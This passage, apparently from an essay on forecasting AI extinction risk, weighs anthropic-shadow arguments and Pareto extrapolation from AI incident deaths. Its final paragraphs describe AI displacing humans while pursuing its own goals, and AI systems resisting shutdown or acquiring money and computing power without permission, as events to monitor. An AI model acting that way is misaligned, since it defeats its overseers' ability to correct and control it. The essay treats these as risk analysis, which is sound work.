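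The range is still a judgement, and lowering its top from one in ten to one in a hundred cuts the unlisted option's own forecast from 1 in 640 to 1 in 1,200. But reserving 10 percent for that option seems modest, because the retraction figures concern published scientific papers, and an argument that AI will behave like an invasive mammal is surely more likely to be flawed than a published paper. The forecaster also has to set the reserve by hand, because stacking would give the unlisted option no weight on a record with no catastrophes.

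### Whether survival counts as evidence

All these calculations treat 70 years without a catastrophe as evidence of a lower rate. If extinction had happened, nobody would be around to record it, so perhaps the lack of a catastrophe in our record is no evidence about the rate.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) contains the best-known version of this argument, applied mainly to natural hazards such as supervolcanoes. Suppose an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50 of the other 500. Observers therefore exist in 550 histories, and only 50 of those, or one in 11, have an eruption on record. The true chance is 5.5 times that share. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and Ćirković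 and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this argument against Briggs. We can't tell whether doomsday preachers are good forecasters, because nobody would survive to notice a correct prediction. Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same worry about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and looked for a bound on the risk that does not depend on the Earth's survival.

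In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the worry is mistaken. Thomas compares two studies of people who have eaten a Mediterranean diet and lived to 100 without a fatal heart attack. If the researcher went looking for centenarians, their avoiding a fatal heart attack is weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher chose them at random when they were young, the fact that all of them reached 100 is excellent evidence for the diet. People who have survived 70 years of AI research resemble the second group, because nothing guaranteed in 1956 that they would still be here.

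In the example with two rates, if there were 1,000 worlds with each rate, people would still be alive after 70 years in 495 of the high-risk worlds and 993 of the low-risk ones. Every surviving world has a record without a catastrophe, but only a third of them have the higher rate, and BMA gives that rate a weight of one third. Being alive is evidence for the lower rate, and once people have taken it into account, the blank record adds nothing.

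Thomas explains the 5.5 in the same way. Survivors see eruptions less often than the true rate would predict, so they should suspect that the true rate is higher than the frequency they observe. But surviving at all suggests a lower rate. In a long record, these effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a good estimate. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues attend too much to the first effect.

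A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose many people each flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that their blue tile gets painted red. People whose tile stays blue will have had fewer heads than average, but their share of heads is still their best estimate of the coin's bias. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a similar example, in which a disaster sometimes turns a planet's sky permanently green. Someone replied to the commenter that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction.

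In reply, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. Jill would certainly treat the Earth's survival as evidence of a low risk. Jack, on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about the history of both planets. The only remaining difference is that Jack knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should affect the probability of an eruption.

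This seems right, though Thomas expects continued controversy over the premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Some philosophers instead treat each person as a random draw from a population of observers. They then have to decide who belongs in that population, which is another reference class problem. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that this choice makes no real difference if the population is large enough.

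Whether to count survival as evidence matters less for BMA than the literature suggests. A forecaster who ignored survival would leave the weights at one half each and forecast 1 in 198, compared with 1 in 295 for one who counted it. The choice matters more for stacking, because without the 70 years of survival there are no scored cases from which to set the weights.

(The dispute also complicates one of Ord and colleagues' examples. They present the Brookhaven analysis as flawed because it ignored this selection effect, as Tegmark and Bostrom had pointed out. If Thomas is right, leaving it out did no harm and the correction was the mistake. Either way, experts published a bad argument about the end of the world, which rather supports Ord and colleagues.)

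Another reason to discount the quiet years is that AI systems could not have killed everyone in most of them. A chess program from 1970, for example, could not have ended humanity under either class. If only the last five years count, BMA gives a forecast of 1 in 203, nearly the same as ignoring survival would give.

### Scoring classes on lesser incidents

Smaller disasters leave survivors and happen more often, so they could provide a better record. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller disasters. Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from small asteroid craters to large ones and comparing the result with other bodies in the solar system.

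Freitas-Groff fitted several distributions to the deaths recorded in a database of AI incidents and extrapolated them to 8 billion deaths. The normal and lognormal distributions gave a yearly chance that rounded to zero. Pareto distributions, which have much heavier tails, gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600, depending on which harms were counted. None of the distributions passed a test of fit. At most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and Freitas-Groff advises great scepticism about the extrapolations.

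An invented example with more data shows how severity could still inform the weights. Suppose one AI incident a year kills at least ten people, and 30 such incidents are on record. A Pareto distribution gives each incident a chance of

(10/x)^α

of killing more than x people, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. For a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of killing 8 billion, α has to be 0.22, which implies that half of the incidents kill more than about 220 people. For 1 in 10,000, α is 0.45 and the median is 47 deaths.

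Suppose the recorded incidents are milder than either class predicts, with a geometric mean of 27 deaths. The 1 in 10,000 class then outscores the 1 in 100 class by 14 log points, or odds of more than a million to one. Seventy years without a catastrophe favored it by only two to one. A distribution with α = 1 fits best, beating the 1 in 10,000 class by another 7.5 log points, and it implies a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 800 million.

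That number is not credible. With 30 incidents, α could easily be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.36, and the yearly chance of extinction anywhere from 1 in 520,000 to less than 1 in a trillion. Even this range assumes that a curve fitted mostly to incidents with dozens of deaths keeps its shape up to 8 billion deaths. It might not, because emergency services might contain the damage, or panic might multiply it, at the scale of a city, country or continent. The calculation also assumes that future AI systems will cause the same kinds of incidents at the same rate as past ones, which is doubtful when the systems are changing so quickly.

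The most questionable assumption is that extinction would be a very large accident. Freitas-Groff observes that killing every human by accident is difficult, but a system pursuing a goal might do it more easily. Gorillas lost most of their habitat because humans were pursuing their own goals, not because of a series of growing industrial accidents. If AI displaced humans in a similar way, the number of people previously killed by faulty software would be a poor guide to the risk.

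A forecaster can allow for this by dividing the 1 in 100 class in two. In the accident version, extinction lies on the same curve as ordinary incidents, so α is 0.22. In the displacement version, ordinary incidents follow the best-fitting curve and extinction has a separate cause. Suppose extinction also has a separate cause in the 1 in 10,000 class, and that this class starts with half of the weight and the two versions with a quarter each. Updating on the 30 incidents practically eliminates the accident version and leaves the 1 in 10,000 class with twice the weight of the displacement version. Updating on the 70 quiet years then gives a forecast of about 1 in 480, instead of 1 in 295.

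The displacement version now supplies nearly all of the forecast, and deaths from ordinary incidents can't test it. Testing it would require a record of similar but less severe events, such as AI systems resisting shutdown or acquiring money and computing power without permission. Its supporters would first have to say how often they expect such events if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100, and how much less often if it is 1 in 10,000.
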